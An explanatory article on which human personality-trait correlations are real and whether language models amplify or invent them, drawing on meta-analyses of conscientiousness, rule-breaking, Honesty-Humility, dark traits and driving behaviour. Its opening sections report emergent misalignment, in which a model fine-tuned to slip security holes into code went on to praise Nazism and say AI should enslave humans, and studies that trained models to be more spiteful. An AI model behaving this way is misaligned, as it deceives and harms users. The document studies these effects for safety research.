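# Which correlations between human traits are real, and which do language models amplify or invent?

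## What does it mean for two traits to be correlated?

A trait correlation is a number that describes how strongly people who are high on one personality trait tend to be high, or low, on another. Psychologists estimate these numbers from questionnaires, ratings and records of behavior. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text written by and about people, and their output also shows trait correlations, only some of which match the human ones.

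The difference became important for AI safety after an odd result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The retrained model then produced answers praising Nazi ideology or stating that AI should enslave humans, even on questions unrelated to code. It gave such harmful answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

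*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for why training a model to slip security holes into a customer's code can also make it malicious. It proposes that people who do this are more likely than most to wish others harm, and that a model that has learned this correlation from text will move towards ill will when it is trained to write such code. The first part is a claim about people, so we can check it against measurements of people.

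### The traits

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, and people have it to different degrees. According to *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, the psychologist Gordon Allport identified 18,000 terms for describing personality and tried to reduce them to a few basic categories. Later researchers did much of the sorting with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questionnaire items or trait words whose scores rise and fall together across people. They treated each group as a sign of one broader trait.

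The Big Five came out of two lines of research, one on the vocabulary of many languages and one on standard questionnaires (*Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*). The five traits are extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control and attention to detail), neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood) and openness (curiosity and willingness to consider new ideas).

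HEXACO is a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that grew out of the same kind of vocabulary studies. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness carry over largely unchanged, as *Development and validation of an instrument to measure personality in adolescence* notes, while agreeableness and neuroticism are rearranged. The sixth trait is Honesty-Humility. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* gives its creators' definition, "the tendency to be fair and genuine in dealing with others", even when one could exploit them and get away with it. Its four parts are sincerity, fairness, lack of greed, and modesty. The Big Five captures this trait only weakly, according to *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment*, so a study using only the Big Five can miss much of what separates honest people from manipulative ones.

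The dark traits narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy make up the Dark Triad, and adding sadism makes the Dark Tetrad. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* characterizes narcissism by arrogance and superiority, Machiavellianism by cynicism and manipulation, and psychopathy by callousness and recklessness. The three Dark Triad traits correlate with one another at between 0.25 and 0.50, according to *Beyond the Pale*. In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common…*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) gave 1,676 adults questionnaires on 16 dark traits, with statements such as "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others". They used the answers to estimate the Dark Factor, the proposed common core of all dark traits. It is defined as a tendency to pursue one's own gain while ignoring, accepting or provoking harm to others, together with beliefs that excuse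 this behavior.

Horsten and colleagues describe psychopathy as a blend of meanness and disinhibition. Disinhibition means poor planning and weak impulse control, which are not malicious in themselves, so a psychopathy score can mix ill will with something close to carelessness. If psychopathy correlates with low conscientiousness, some of that correlation may come from the questionnaire's own items on planning and impulse control.

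### The correlation coefficient

To compute a correlation, take each person's score on a trait, subtract the group's average and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Do the same for the other trait. Multiply each person's two results together and average the products over everybody:

r = average of (z₁ × z₂)

If people who are above average on one trait are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. If they are mostly below average on the other, r is negative. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1. At either limit, a person's score on one trait exactly predicts their score on the other, and at 0 the traits have no straight-line relationship.

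A number like 0.3 means little to most people on its own. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out how to turn it into a probability. Suppose both traits follow the bell curve, and do so jointly. Then someone above the median on one trait is above the median on the other with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The reason is geometric. Suppose we plot each person as a point, with one trait on each axis, and rescale the plot so that the cloud of points is round. For each trait, the people above the median now lie on one side of a straight line through the centre. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r). At r = 0 the lines are perpendicular, and exactly half of the people above the median on one trait are also above it on the other. As r rises, the angle shrinks and this share grows. It equals 1 − arccos(r)/π,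 which is the formula above written differently.

If two traits correlate at 0.1, a person who is above average on one has a 53% chance of being above average on the other. The chance is 60% at a correlation of 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 40% at −0.3. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, repeats Dunlap's example of the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. A father of above-average height has a son of above-average height 63% of the time.

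A correlation of 0.3 is still large by the standards of psychology. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call it a large effect and cite a review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology in which the average was 0.19. For comparison, height and weight correlate at 0.44 among American adults, and taking a painkiller such as ibuprofen correlates with relief at 0.14. They also warn against squaring r and saying that a correlation of 0.3 "explains only 9%" of the variation, because squaring makes real effects look trivial.

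A correlation of 0.3 is worth knowing about, but 40 of every 100 people above the median on one trait are still below it on the other. Even if writing insecure code and wishing others harm were correlated that strongly in people, many sloppy or sneaky programmers would wish nobody any harm.

### Across people and within one person

All of these numbers compare people with each other. They do not say what happens to one person who changes.

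A correlation between people sometimes also holds within each person. In an example from *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also gets heavier. But Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collect cases where the correlation reverses within a person. People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, yet any one person who tries to speed up makes more mistakes. Coffee could make everyone who drinks it more neurotic even if coffee drinkers are calmer on average than other people, perhaps because calm people worry less about their health and so drink more coffee.

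The clearest personality example concerns neuroticism and conscientiousness. In *It depends how you look at it*, Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian gave 115 managers at three Australian companies an ordinary personality questionnaire, and later a handheld computer that beeped five times a working day for three weeks. At each beep, the managers rated how tense, frustrated or sad they felt, and how hard and systematically they were working. On the questionnaire, the two traits correlated at −0.45, so more neurotic managers tended to be less conscientious. The correlation between the managers' average momentary ratings was also negative, at −0.26. But within each manager, the relation from moment to moment was slightly positive on average, at 0.11. When managers felt worse than usual, they tended to be working harder than usual. Deadlines may produce both the stress and the effort, or hard work may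 simply be unpleasant; these data are not enough to tell which. For 28% of the managers, the within-person relation was negative.

The −0.45 correlation therefore doesn't show that calming a manager down would make that manager more diligent. Using human trait correlations to predict what training will do to a model has the same problem, because the correlations compare many people, while training changes one system.

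### Three kinds of human evidence

The managers' numbers all came from self-report, in which people describe themselves. A known weakness of self-report is that people who want to look good, or who sincerely think well of themselves, will rate themselves higher on every desirable trait, and that alone makes those ratings correlate.

Ratings by friends, parents or colleagues avoid people's tendency to flatter themselves. But raters have an implicit personality theory, meaning unspoken beliefs about which traits go together, and they may fill in what they have not seen. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Biesanz and West in which the Big Five traits were less correlated with one another when self, peer and parent ratings were combined than when any single source was used.

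Observed behaviour is what people do, such as whether they cheat on a test or turn up on time. It matches self-report only loosely. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), citing the psychologist Walter Mischel, gives about 0.30 as the usual correlation in people between a self-reported trait and matching behaviour. Funder and Ozer report that Mischel originally proposed 0.30 as the upper limit, and that another psychologist later raised it to 0.40. The claim that conscientious people are honest is therefore much stronger when it is based on whether people return lost wallets than on their questionnaire answers. All three kinds of evidence contain random error, which weakens the correlations that researchers measure.

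### How a language model gets a character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of books, news, code and forum posts. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes some grasp of character. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model must represent what David wants and what sort of man he is.

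That text includes both real and fictional people, and even the real ones appear as somebody chose to describe them. The trait patterns a model can learn from it therefore reflect both how people are and how writers portray them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and Betley and colleagues used it to train models to write insecure code. A persona is a character that a model enacts in its output, such as the helpful assistant that users talk to. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Under this hypothesis, each training example is evidence about what sort of character is speaking.

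If the hypothesis is right and training selects among many possible writers, correlations across people are the relevant ones. If training instead alters one fixed character, correlations within one person over time, like those in the study of managers with beeping computers, are the better guide, and even the sign of the effect is uncertain. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A shorter post, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, also raises the concern that longer and heavier post-training will make future systems less persona-like.

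### Comparing models with people

A model's trait correlation can relate to the human one in four ways. The table illustrates these with made-up figures for conscientiousness and willingness to exploit others. Its last two columns give the chance that someone above the median on conscientiousness is also above the median on willingness to exploit others.

| Relation | r in people | r in the model | Chance, people | Chance, model |
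|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved: the model matches people | −0.3 | −0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| Amplified: same sign, but stronger | −0.3 | −0.7 | 40% | 25% |
| Invented: people show about none | 0 | −0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| Reversed: opposite sign | −0.3 | 0.2 | 40% | 56% |

The labels are only as accurate as the figures in the human column. If random error has shrunk a human figure, a model can appear to amplify a link that it has got about right.

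Researchers fill in the model column in four ways. The closest to ordinary psychology is to have a model simulate people. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models received the Big Five answers of 816 real people and role-played each person's answers on nine other scales. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the model received each of 272 people's answers to one questionnaire and filled in six others as that person, item by item. Every simulated person ends up with a set of scores, so researchers can compute r across them just as they would across real people.

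Researchers can also look inside a model. Its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a trait direction is a direction in the space of such lists that separates text showing a trait from text showing its opposite. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that trait representations built one at a time in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct are arranged much like a structure derived from millions of human ratings. Because those ratings are judgements about people, the match supports the view that the model has absorbed people's implicit personality theory, but it doesn't show whether that theory is accurate.

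Researchers can question a model by giving it a personality questionnaire to answer as itself, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that what models say about themselves does not reliably predict how they behave. Researchers can instead score behaviour directly. For instance, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* counts a model as planful if it states a plan at each step of a task.

The remaining way is to train a model towards one trait and measure which others change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time, by prompting and by training, and scored the altered models on the other 23. They call the side effects spillover. Spillover is a change in one system, so it is not a correlation in the sense of the formula above. A correlation is symmetrical by definition, but spillover need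 not be. Hunter and colleagues found that making a model more spiteful shifted its reasoning style far more than changing its reasoning style shifted its spitefulness.

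## Are conscientious people also rule-followers, and are rule-breakers antisocial?

Conscientious people break somewhat fewer rules than other people, and employees who break rules at work are more likely than most to mistreat their colleagues. Both links are real, but they have many exceptions. Whether someone harms or exploits others depends more on agreeableness and Honesty-Humility than on conscientiousness. In experiments where people can lie for money with no risk of detection, conscientious people lie about as often as others.

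Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The broadest, *Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles* (Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, 2026), pools existing meta-analyses. It covers 46 articles and 62 variables such as theft, aggression and dishonesty, with more than 850,000 participants. The correlations below are raw, meaning as observed, unless the text calls them corrected. A corrected correlation estimates what researchers would have found if both measures had been free of random error. In this literature it is usually at least a quarter larger than the raw one.

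### Conscientiousness and rule-following

The most direct evidence comes from asking students how often they break their school's or teacher's rules. Conscientiousness correlates with this rule-breaking at −0.16 in five samples with 1,400 students, according to Wilmot and colleagues. By Dunlap's formula, a student above the median on conscientiousness has about a 45% chance of being above the median on rule-breaking. The correlation for agreeableness is about the same, at −0.17, so following school rules is no more characteristic of conscientious students than of agreeable ones.

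Conscientiousness correlates at −0.21 with missing classes or arriving late and −0.23 with cheating on tests, but only −0.12 with plagiarism and −0.09 with gaining an advantage by lying or inventing excuses. For academic dishonesty as a whole, *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty*, which covers 75 samples and more than 27,000 participants, gives corrected correlations of −0.25 with conscientiousness and −0.13 with agreeableness.

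There is more research on workplaces. Psychologists define workplace deviance as voluntary behaviour that violates an organisation's important norms and so harms the organisation or its members. Examples include arriving late, stealing from the employer and insulting coworkers. Conscientiousness correlates with overall deviance at −0.29 across 48 samples totalling about 15,000 people. It correlates more strongly with offences against the employer (−0.33) than with offences against coworkers (−0.19).

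Most of these answers came from the employees themselves. When other people rate the employee's deviance, its correlation with conscientiousness weakens to −0.15. Self-reports may inflate the link, or supervisors and coworkers may miss much of the deviance.

The link is unlikely to be only a matter of self-presentation, because it also appears in a much larger set of data based on other people's ratings or on records. Across 37 samples with 59,076 people, conscientiousness correlates at −0.25 with what Wilmot and colleagues call irresponsible behaviour, such as poor attendance, disciplinary actions and failure to follow directions. The correlation for agreeableness is only −0.08. This is the best evidence that conscientious people more often do what their organisation asks of them.

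Conscientiousness and rule-following are linked partly by definition. Several Big Five questionnaires count dutifulness, the tendency to stick to one's obligations, as part of conscientiousness. People who say they keep their promises and follow instructions score higher on conscientiousness as a result, so we should expect that score to predict whether they follow instructions.

### Rule-breaking and harm to others

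People who cheat their employer tend to mistreat their colleagues too. The correlation between the two kinds of deviance is 0.62 after correction, according to *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (2007). Someone above the median on one has roughly a 71% chance of being above the median on the other.

That is a strong link by the standards of personality research, but it doesn't show that rule-breakers in general are antisocial. Researchers often measure both kinds of deviance with the same questionnaire, which probably raises the figure. More importantly, the definition of workplace deviance requires harm. An employee who ignores a pointless dress code may not count as deviant, so these studies are mostly about people who break rules that protect somebody.

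Conduct that is more plainly antisocial, such as stealing, stalking, bullying and delinquency, correlates more strongly with low agreeableness than with low conscientiousness. Wilmot and colleagues report correlations of −0.37 for agreeableness and −0.24 for conscientiousness, each from 44 samples with nearly 15,000 people. For aggression, the correlations are −0.32 and −0.16. For irresponsible behaviour at work, by contrast, conscientiousness was clearly the better predictor.

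The figures for antisocial behaviour combine two earlier meta-analyses. Miller and Lynam (2001) found correlations of −0.31 with agreeableness and −0.23 with conscientiousness, and Jones, Miller and Lynam (2011) found −0.41 and −0.25. The conscientiousness figures are close and the agreeableness figures differ more, but agreeableness has the stronger correlation in both.

Part of the remaining link between conscientiousness and antisocial behaviour may really belong to agreeableness, because the two traits go together. Their correlation is 0.27 in data from about a million people, so someone above the median on one has about a 59% chance of being above it on the other. A partial correlation estimates how two things would correlate among people who are equal on a third. If C is conscientiousness, B is the bad behaviour and A is agreeableness, it is

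r(C,B given A) = [r(C,B) − r(C,A) × r(A,B)] / √[(1 − r(C,A)²) × (1 − r(A,B)²)]

Controlling for agreeableness shrinks the pooled correlation between conscientiousness and antisocial behaviour from −0.24 to about −0.16, and the correlation between conscientiousness and aggression from −0.16 to about −0.08. These estimates are rough because each combines three correlations from different groups of people, but they suggest that a conscientious person is only slightly less aggressive than an equally agreeable person who is less conscientious.

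Laboratory studies of aggression show the same pattern. In a typical study, participants can punish an opponent with blasts of noise. The review includes Hyatt and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of these studies, which covered about 1,000 participants. Agreeableness correlated with aggression at −0.20 and conscientiousness at −0.04.

One conflicting result in the review carries little weight against the evidence from 44 samples. Both traits have a correlation of about −0.01 with criminality across five samples totalling 4,149 people. The reported spread between those five samples is zero to two decimal places, but with around 830 people in each, chance alone should scatter the correlations by about 0.035. The near-zero figure may therefore reflect how the original analysts calculated it more than a real lack of relationship between the traits and criminality.

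### The Dark Factor and Honesty-Humility

A correlation with antisocial behaviour doesn't show what antisocial people have in common. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed one answer in 2018. They argue that all the dark traits are different expressions of a single disposition, which they call the Dark Factor.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists infer from this that there is a general intelligence. Similarly, people who agree with spiteful statements tend to agree with entitled and manipulative ones. Moshagen and his coauthors infer that dark traits share a core of harmful selfishness and excuses for it, such as that the victim deserved it or that everyone else would do the same. They describe each trait as this core plus something of its own, such as the narcissist's conviction of superiority.

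A common factor doesn't prove a single cause, because several causes that tend to occur together would produce much the same pattern of answers. Still, the emphasis on excuses fits research on cheating. *A Meta-Analysis of Individual Difference Correlates of Academic Dishonesty* (Lee, Gau and Kuncel, 2018) compared 21 possible predictors. The strongest were psychopathy (0.41), neutralization (explaining away one's own misconduct, 0.36) and impulsivity (0.31). The Big Five were weak predictors.

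The figure for psychopathy needs some caution. *Trait aggression is associated with five‐factor personality traits in males* points out that the criteria for psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder rest partly on a person's history of aggressive and antisocial acts. Some correlation between psychopathy and past antisocial behavior is therefore built into the criteria.

The definition of the Dark Factor doesn't mention rules. A landlord who uses every legal means to drive out an elderly tenant may score high on it without breaking a rule. A nurse who lets a dying patient's family stay past visiting hours breaks a rule but shows the opposite disposition. Rule-breaking and a high Dark Factor score usually go together because most rules exist to stop people from hurting or cheating each other, so the link should weaken where rules serve other purposes.

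Honesty-Humility is nearly the opposite of the Dark Factor, and researchers disagree about whether it is a separate trait or one end of a broader agreeableness. Hunter and colleagues, who used human trait correlations to predict spillover in language models, cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Howard and Van Zandt for its correlations with two dark traits, about −0.55 with Machiavellianism and −0.40 with narcissism. They also cite a 2014 study for a correlation of about −0.45 with spitefulness. Their list has no number for the link between rule-based moral reasoning and rule-following, only a verbal argument. This gap matters because rule-following is one of the most important traits for an AI system.

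Honesty-Humility predicts bad behaviour at work about as well as conscientiousness does. *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 studies and found correlations with workplace deviance of −0.35 for Honesty-Humility and −0.33 for conscientiousness. The correlation for HEXACO agreeableness, which is mostly about patience and forgiveness, was only −0.17.

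In one analysis that used all six HEXACO traits together to predict workplace deviance, Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness each accounted for about 40% of what the traits could explain. This suggests that willingness to exploit others contributes to deviance separately from laziness or impulsiveness, because one trait should have been largely redundant if both measured the same underlying goodness. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that HEXACO explained 32% of the variation in deviance, while the Big Five, which covers Honesty-Humility only weakly, explained just 19%.

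### The parts of conscientiousness

The parts of conscientiousness, called facets, don't all correlate with other traits in the same way. The HEXACO personality model has four: diligence (close to what other researchers call industriousness), organization (close to orderliness), prudence (a tendency to think before acting), and perfectionism (concern with detail). HEXACO has no separate scale for dutifulness.

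In the 2020 meta-analysis, the correlations with workplace deviance were −0.29 for prudence, −0.28 for diligence, −0.25 for organization and −0.16 for perfectionism, based on 12 studies with about 3,500 people. The correlation for perfectionism is clearly weaker than the other three, which are too similar to rank with confidence.

The differences between facets are larger when all 24 HEXACO facets are used together to predict deviance, as Pletzer and colleagues did with complete data on 2,570 people. Diligence and prudence kept most of their importance, while organization added very little. Perfectionism changed sign, so that among people who were equally diligent, prudent, fair and so on, the perfectionists were slightly more deviant. That effect is tiny, and effects of this kind often depend on which other predictors are included, so it isn't a reason to distrust perfectionists. But being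 careful about details doesn't predict better conduct in these data once we know how hard a person works and how much they think before acting.

Diligence is also more strongly related to deviance against the employer than to deviance against coworkers, with corrected correlations of −0.45 and −0.29. This makes sense, because laziness is itself a form of deviance against the employer.

The facet that best predicted deviance was fairness, the part of Honesty-Humility that covers avoiding fraud and corruption. It had a correlation of −0.42 with deviance and explained 19% of the variation by itself. Fairness and diligence, two short scales, together explained 24%, as much as all six broad traits combined. Fairness has an advantage as a predictor, though, because some of its items are about whether the person would steal or take a bribe, which is nearly the same as asking about deviance.

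Research with Big Five facets broadly agrees. Vize, Miller and Lynam (2018), in *FFM facets and their relations with different forms of antisocial behavior*, note that facets improve the prediction of antisocial behaviour beyond the broad traits, and that the most important correlates are antagonism (low agreeableness) and disinhibition. According to *A Meta-Analytic Test of Redundancy and Relative Importance of the Dark Triad*, the facets consistently linked to psychopathy include straightforwardness, a facet of agreeableness, and deliberation, a facet of conscientiousness. Deliberation is nearly the same as prudence. So the part of conscientiousness most clearly linked to dark traits is thinking before acting. Tidiness and attention to detail have much less to do with them, which makes it hard to infer ill will from careless work.

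### Cheating for money

Questionnaires can only record what people say about themselves. In a cheating experiment, the participant rolls a die or tosses a coin and reports the result. One outcome pays, typically €5. Nobody else sees the result, so any participant can claim the money whatever the outcome.

The experimenter never learns who lied but can work out how many did. Suppose that the winning outcome has probability p and that a share d of people will claim it whatever happens. The share of people who say they won is then

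P(yes) = d + (1 − d) × p

In one study of 200 people, the chance of winning honestly was 25%, yet 45% said they had won. The share willing to lie was therefore d = (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 27%.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 such studies with 5,002 responses. They built the equation into a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, so that they would not mistake lucky winners for liars. Across the studies, about 26% of people were willing to lie.

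People who scored higher on Honesty-Humility were less likely to lie. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly halved the odds of lying (an odds ratio of 0.53, where 1 would mean no effect). The estimated chance of lying was 38% for people one standard deviation below average and 15% for people one standard deviation above it.

The odds ratio for conscientiousness was 0.86, but it rose to 0.94 after controlling for Honesty-Humility, and the data then favoured no effect over some effect by 3.5 to 1. The same adjustment raised the odds ratio for Big Five agreeableness from 0.75 to 0.97, so its apparent effect came almost entirely from its overlap with Honesty-Humility.

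An odds ratio is hard to compare with the correlations above. If we think of willingness to lie as a hidden quantity that varies smoothly between people, and write b for the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, then an approximate correlation is

r ≈ b / √(b² + π²/3)

This gives about −0.33 for Honesty-Humility and −0.08 for HEXACO conscientiousness. In studies of workplace deviance the two traits were almost level.

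The Honesty-Humility questionnaire practically asks people whether they cheat, but that probably isn't the only reason it predicts lying. Heck and colleagues found that all four parts of the trait predicted lying about equally well, including modesty and lack of greed, which don't mention cheating. Half of the studies also left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the die roll, and the link was no weaker in those, so people were probably not just trying to match answers they remembered.

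Lee and Ashton, the creators of HEXACO, had suggested that people who are willing to exploit others would break fewer laws if they were also highly conscientious, because they would like rules and order. If so, conscientiousness should make people low in Honesty-Humility cheat less. The die-roll data favoured the absence of any such effect by 14 to 1, so a love of order doesn't seem to make selfish people honest when nobody is watching. But cheating on a private die roll is very different from breaking the law, and conscientious exploiters may still obey the law where they worry about the police.

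One lie about one die roll is a poor measure of a person's general honesty. Hartshorne and May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in the 1920s, found that a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another. This inconsistency limits how strongly any trait can correlate with a single act, but it doesn't explain why conscientiousness predicts the same act so much less well than Honesty-Humility does.

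### Following bad or pointless rules

The rules so far have mostly been good ones. To find out how rule-following relates to good character, we also need cases where obeying a rule helps nobody or hurts someone.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran experiments on more than 14,000 people with an arbitrary rule that cost participants money to follow. Between 55% and 70% followed it, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have harmed no one. Respect for rules as such is therefore common. It would also be strange to call the other 30% to 45% antisocial for breaking an arbitrary rule to keep their money.

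Obedience can lead people to harm others. Bègue and colleagues (2015) studied 66 French adults who had taken part in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, staged as a television game show. The host told them to give another contestant what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Eight months later, the researchers measured the participants' personalities in a telephone survey that seemed unrelated. The more conscientious and more agreeable participants had been willing to give stronger shocks.

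Conscientiousness and agreeableness are the two Big Five traits that go with less antisocial behaviour everywhere else in this section. The likely explanation is that conscientious people do as they are told and agreeable people dislike confrontation. These are usually good habits, but they can lead people to do harm when the person in charge demands something cruel. With only 66 people, the margin of error on any correlation is about ±0.24, so the study is a warning that this can happen but gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

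Attachment to rules can also come with hostility. Psychologists use the term right-wing authoritarianism for a combination of conventionalism, submission to authority and aggression on authority's behalf. Sibley and Duckitt's 2008 meta-analysis found that conscientious people score slightly higher on it. People who score high on it may be scrupulous about rules and harsh towards anyone who breaks them, so a scale that counts rule-following as kindness would greatly overestimate how kind they are.

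### Human benchmarks

The table lists the human figures to compare a model's correlations against. A dash means the source doesn't give that figure, and "about" means the figure is approximate. The two correlations for cheating for money are converted from odds ratios.

| Pair | Raw r | Corrected r | Kind of evidence | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 0.27 | 0.35 | Mostly questionnaires, about 1 million people | Wilmot and colleagues | High |
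| Conscientiousness and breaking school rules | −0.16 | −0.20 | Self-report, 1,400 people | Wilmot and colleagues | Moderate |
| Conscientiousness and irresponsible behaviour at work | −0.25 | −0.37 | Records and ratings by others, 59,076 people | Wilmot and colleagues | High |
| Conscientiousness and antisocial behaviour | −0.24 | −0.30 | Self-report, ratings, interviews and records, 14,892 people | Wilmot and colleagues | High for the sign, moderate for the size |
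| Agreeableness and antisocial behaviour | −0.37 | −0.46 | Self-report, ratings, interviews and records, 14,859 people | Wilmot and colleagues | High |
| Deviance against employer and against coworkers | – | 0.62 | Mostly self-report | *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* | Moderate; harm is part of the definition |
| Honesty-Humility and workplace deviance | −0.35 | −0.42 | Mostly self-report, 8,875 people | Pletzer and colleagues | High for the sign, moderate for the size |
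| Honesty-Humility and Machiavellianism | about −0.55 | – | Questionnaires | Howard and Van Zandt, as cited by Hunter and colleagues | Moderate |
| Honesty-Humility and cheating for money | about −0.33 | – | Behaviour, about 5,000 responses | Heck and colleagues | High |
| Conscientiousness and cheating for money | about −0.08 | – | Behaviour, about 5,000 responses | Heck and colleagues | High that it is small |
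| Conscientiousness and obeying a harmful order | positive | – | Behaviour, 66 people | Bègue and colleagues | Low |

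## Are careless people more likely to be antisocial?

People who habitually act without thinking about the consequences are more likely than most to break the law and mistreat others, but the evidence of such a link is weak for people who are merely absent-minded. When ordinary programmers write insecure code, it is usually because nobody asked them for secure code or because they don't know how to write it.

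### Three ways to run a red light

Suppose a driver goes through a red light. She may have been thinking about work and not seen it, which is a lapse of attention. She may have been reading a message on her phone, knowing she might miss a light and not much caring, which is indifference to consequences. Or she may have seen the light and driven through it to save time, which is a deliberate violation. Most people would call her careless in all three cases. Malice, meaning wanting others to come to harm, goes further than any of these, since even a driver who runs the light on purpose rarely wants to hit anybody.

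Driving is a good test case because researchers have long measured slips and deliberate offences in the same people. In 1990 the psychologist James Reason and his colleagues published a study of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, on which drivers rate how often they do various things wrong. *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives examples of the questionnaire's three kinds of item. Errors are misjudgements and failures of observation, such as not checking the mirrors before changing lanes. Lapses are less serious failures of attention or memory, such as forgetting where the car is parked. Violations are deliberate departures from safe driving, such as speeding or tailgating.

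Reason's team found that violations formed a separate group from unintended mistakes. Later researchers have split the items into as many as four groups, some separating aggressive violations from ordinary ones. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) argue in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* that two groups, errors and violations, are the easiest to interpret and hold up best across studies. The DBQ has no separate scale for indifference, which probably shows up mostly among the violations, because someone who speeds usually knows the risk and accepts it.

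### Who makes errors and who commits violations?

The table gives correlations that de Winter and colleagues calculated or collected.

| Correlation with | Violations | Errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.32 | −0.01 | 975 new drivers |
| Sensation seeking | 0.29 | −0.07 | 101 older drivers |
| Recorded speed | 0.24 | −0.08 | 6,353 drivers for violations, 1,086 for errors |
| Self-reported accidents | 0.13 | 0.09 | 57,480 drivers for violations, 66,028 for errors |
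| Recorded accidents | 0.04 | −0.03 | 7 samples for violations, 4 for errors |

Young drivers and thrill-seekers commit more violations, but they don't report more errors. Men also report more violations than women and slightly fewer errors. If a single trait of carelessness caused both violations and errors, we would expect the same people to score high on both. But the age figures could also arise because older drivers become more careful while their eyesight and reactions get worse.

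Drivers with a record of offending follow the same pattern. In a 2013 study by Pasa and colleagues, 50 drivers with a recent history of driving under the influence reported more violations than 106 drivers without one, but the two groups did not clearly differ in errors. Sansone, Lam and Wiederman found a correlation of 0.39 between criminal behaviour and traffic citations. By Dunlap's formula, a person above the median on one has about a 63% chance of being above it on the other. Two psychiatrists wrote in 1949 that "a man drives as he lives", which is partly true of deliberate offences. But citations are mostly for things a driver chose to do, so the correlation is weak evidence about drivers who fail to notice things.

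Among the 975 new drivers, errors and violations correlated at 0.52, which seems to contradict the evidence above, but the true correlation is probably well below that. At 0.52, someone above the median on errors would have a 67% chance of being above it on violations. De Winter and colleagues are unsure whether the correlation is real, because some people may simply give higher ratings to every item, a problem discussed in the next section. They report that in driving simulators, where a computer records the mistakes, errors and violations may even have a slight negative correlation, possibly because drivers who break the rules are rather skilful. The simulator studies are much smaller than the surveys, but they don't rely on drivers' ratings of themselves.

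### Do the questionnaire answers match real driving?

The correlations with accidents look tiny, but even a perfect measure of accident risk would correlate only modestly with accidents, because most drivers have none in any given year. De Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers who differed in their risk of crashing. If m is the average number of accidents per driver, the highest possible correlation was

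r(max) = √(m / (m + 1))

The limit is 0.58 when drivers average half an accident each, which is typical of what people report over three years, and 0.37 when they average 0.16, which is typical of official records. It rises as accidents accumulate. When the researchers combined four surveys of the same 975 drivers, the correlation with self-reported accidents rose from 0.14 to 0.24 for violations and from 0.11 to 0.19 for errors. In a rank-based analysis that included both scores, violations still predicted accidents but errors added almost nothing.

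Critics doubt even these modest figures. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, a reanalysis of the published studies, puts the true correlation between violations and accidents below 0.07 and attributes the rest of the reported correlation to flawed methods and selective publication. An earlier study, *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, found that the questionnaire predicted the accidents drivers reported but not those on record. The records contained more accidents than the drivers reported, so the rarity of accidents doesn't explain this difference. But the study's four samples had only 115 to 291 drivers each, and a true correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss in samples that small.

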